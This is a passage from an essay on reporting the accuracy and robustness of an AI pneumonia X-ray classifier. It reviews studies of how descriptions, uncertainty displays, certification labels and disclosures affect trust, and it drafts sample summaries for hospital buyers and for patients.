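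Telling people where an AI does badly, for example that it misses more pneumonias on grainy images, may help them more than a single figure. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran a study with 225 participants, who had to spot fake reviews or classify satellite images or birds. They found that describing how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases can make people and AI more accurate together.

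Showing the model's uncertainty on each case has worked less well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of reasoning puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with various kinds of AI support. Adding predicted probabilities, heatmaps or explanations to the AI's answer produced no detectable further gain. People also agreed with correct answers much more often than they recovered from wrong ones. A hospital should therefore not assume that displaying a confidence score will keep its radiologists from accepting the classifier's mistakes.

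### What labels and disclosures do to trust

Certification labels mostly raise trust. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample representative by age and gender. Participants rated their trust in AI in one high-stakes scenario, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations. They rated it again after learning that the AI had earned the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes scenarios. No control group rated the AI twice without seeing a label, so some of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

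The label's 35 criteria fall under security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. One reliability criterion requires the provider to safeguard the continuity of the service, but a service that is always available can still misread grainy X-rays. In the 12 interviews that accompanied the survey, some people wanted the label to include accuracy figures, and some thought that a label without them could lead to "blind trust". One wanted to know whether an AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%.

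*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also found, in three studies, that simple certification labels increase people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. People who had seen labelled systems then trusted unlabelled ones less, so a robust product would unfairly lose trust if its maker hadn't applied for a label. However, Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment by Wischnewski and co-workers that found no evidence of increased trust. More trust is also an improvement only if the system deserves it, and none of these results can show whether it does.

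Two experiments with patients and the public address robustness more directly. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. High rather than low performance raised the chance that a patient would trust the device by 16.6 percentage points, and information about regulatory approval raised it by 19.3. Validation on external rather than internal data, roughly the difference between testing at a second hospital and testing at the first, raised it by only 2.8 points.

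Patients may not care where a company tested its device, or they may not have understood why it matters. The labels gave the type of validation but not how much worse the device did elsewhere, so a label such as "79% at a second hospital" might have had a larger effect. High performance raised trust more among patients with high reading health literacy (22.0 points) than among the others (11.1 points). More than three-quarters of the sample had a university degree.

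Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. An AI that did better than a specialist was 32.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that did worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1. Representative training data added 11.9 points compared with no information about the data. But people were no less likely to choose an AI whose training data overrepresented white, male and wealthy people than one with no information about its data.

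That last result may mean that people treat silence as bad news, in which case a company loses little by admitting a weakness. It may also mean that they didn't realise skewed data could make the AI worse for them, in which case the disclosure failed. If the first explanation is right, the X-ray company has less reason to worry about printing its 79%. But the experiment can't show which is right, and hospital buyers may react differently from patients.

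None of these experiments showed readers a system's accuracy in ordinary and changed conditions side by side and measured how they used it. Researchers could run such a test without much difficulty. They could give half of a group of radiologists only the 92% and the other half the full table, then have all of them read ordinary and grainy X-rays with the classifier's help. The table would have worked if the radiologists who saw it relied on the classifier less than the other group did for grainy images, and just as much for ordinary ones. If they relied on it less for both, the table would have failed, because it would only have made them more suspicious.

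### The same report for a hospital and for a patient

A hospital buyer has to decide whether to buy the classifier, where to use it and what to check first. The short version for buyers therefore keeps the counts and the failed tests, and adds what to do about each:

> In 1,000 ordinary X-rays, the classifier made 80 mistakes and missed 30 of 200 pneumonias. With light grain, it made 140 mistakes and missed 80 pneumonias. With heavy grain, it made 210 mistakes. Hospitals should keep scanners well maintained and have a radiologist read grainy images without the classifier. At a second hospital, the classifier made 210 mistakes in 1,000 X-rays, mostly false alarms, and failed the company's own test. Each hospital should try it on its own X-rays before relying on it, and count the results for older patients separately. When testers altered the images too faintly for a radiologist to notice,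 the classifier made at least 590 mistakes in 1,000. Hospitals should restrict who can change image files, and should not use the classifier where someone may have a reason to tamper with them.

A patient can't choose the scanner or protect the files, and needs only the row for their own hospital. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, patients wanted to know about accuracy and limitations, and asked for explanations of risks such as false positives and negatives. Several expected their clinician to go through the label with them. A version for patients at the second hospital, provided that a radiologist there really does read every image, might be:

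> A computer program helps your radiologist look for pneumonia on your chest X-ray. In a test on 1,000 X-rays from this hospital, it was right 790 times and wrong 210 times. It flagged pneumonia in 190 people who did not have it and missed it in 20 of the 100 people who did. A radiologist also looks at every X-ray and makes the final decision. If your result is clear but you still feel ill, tell your doctor.
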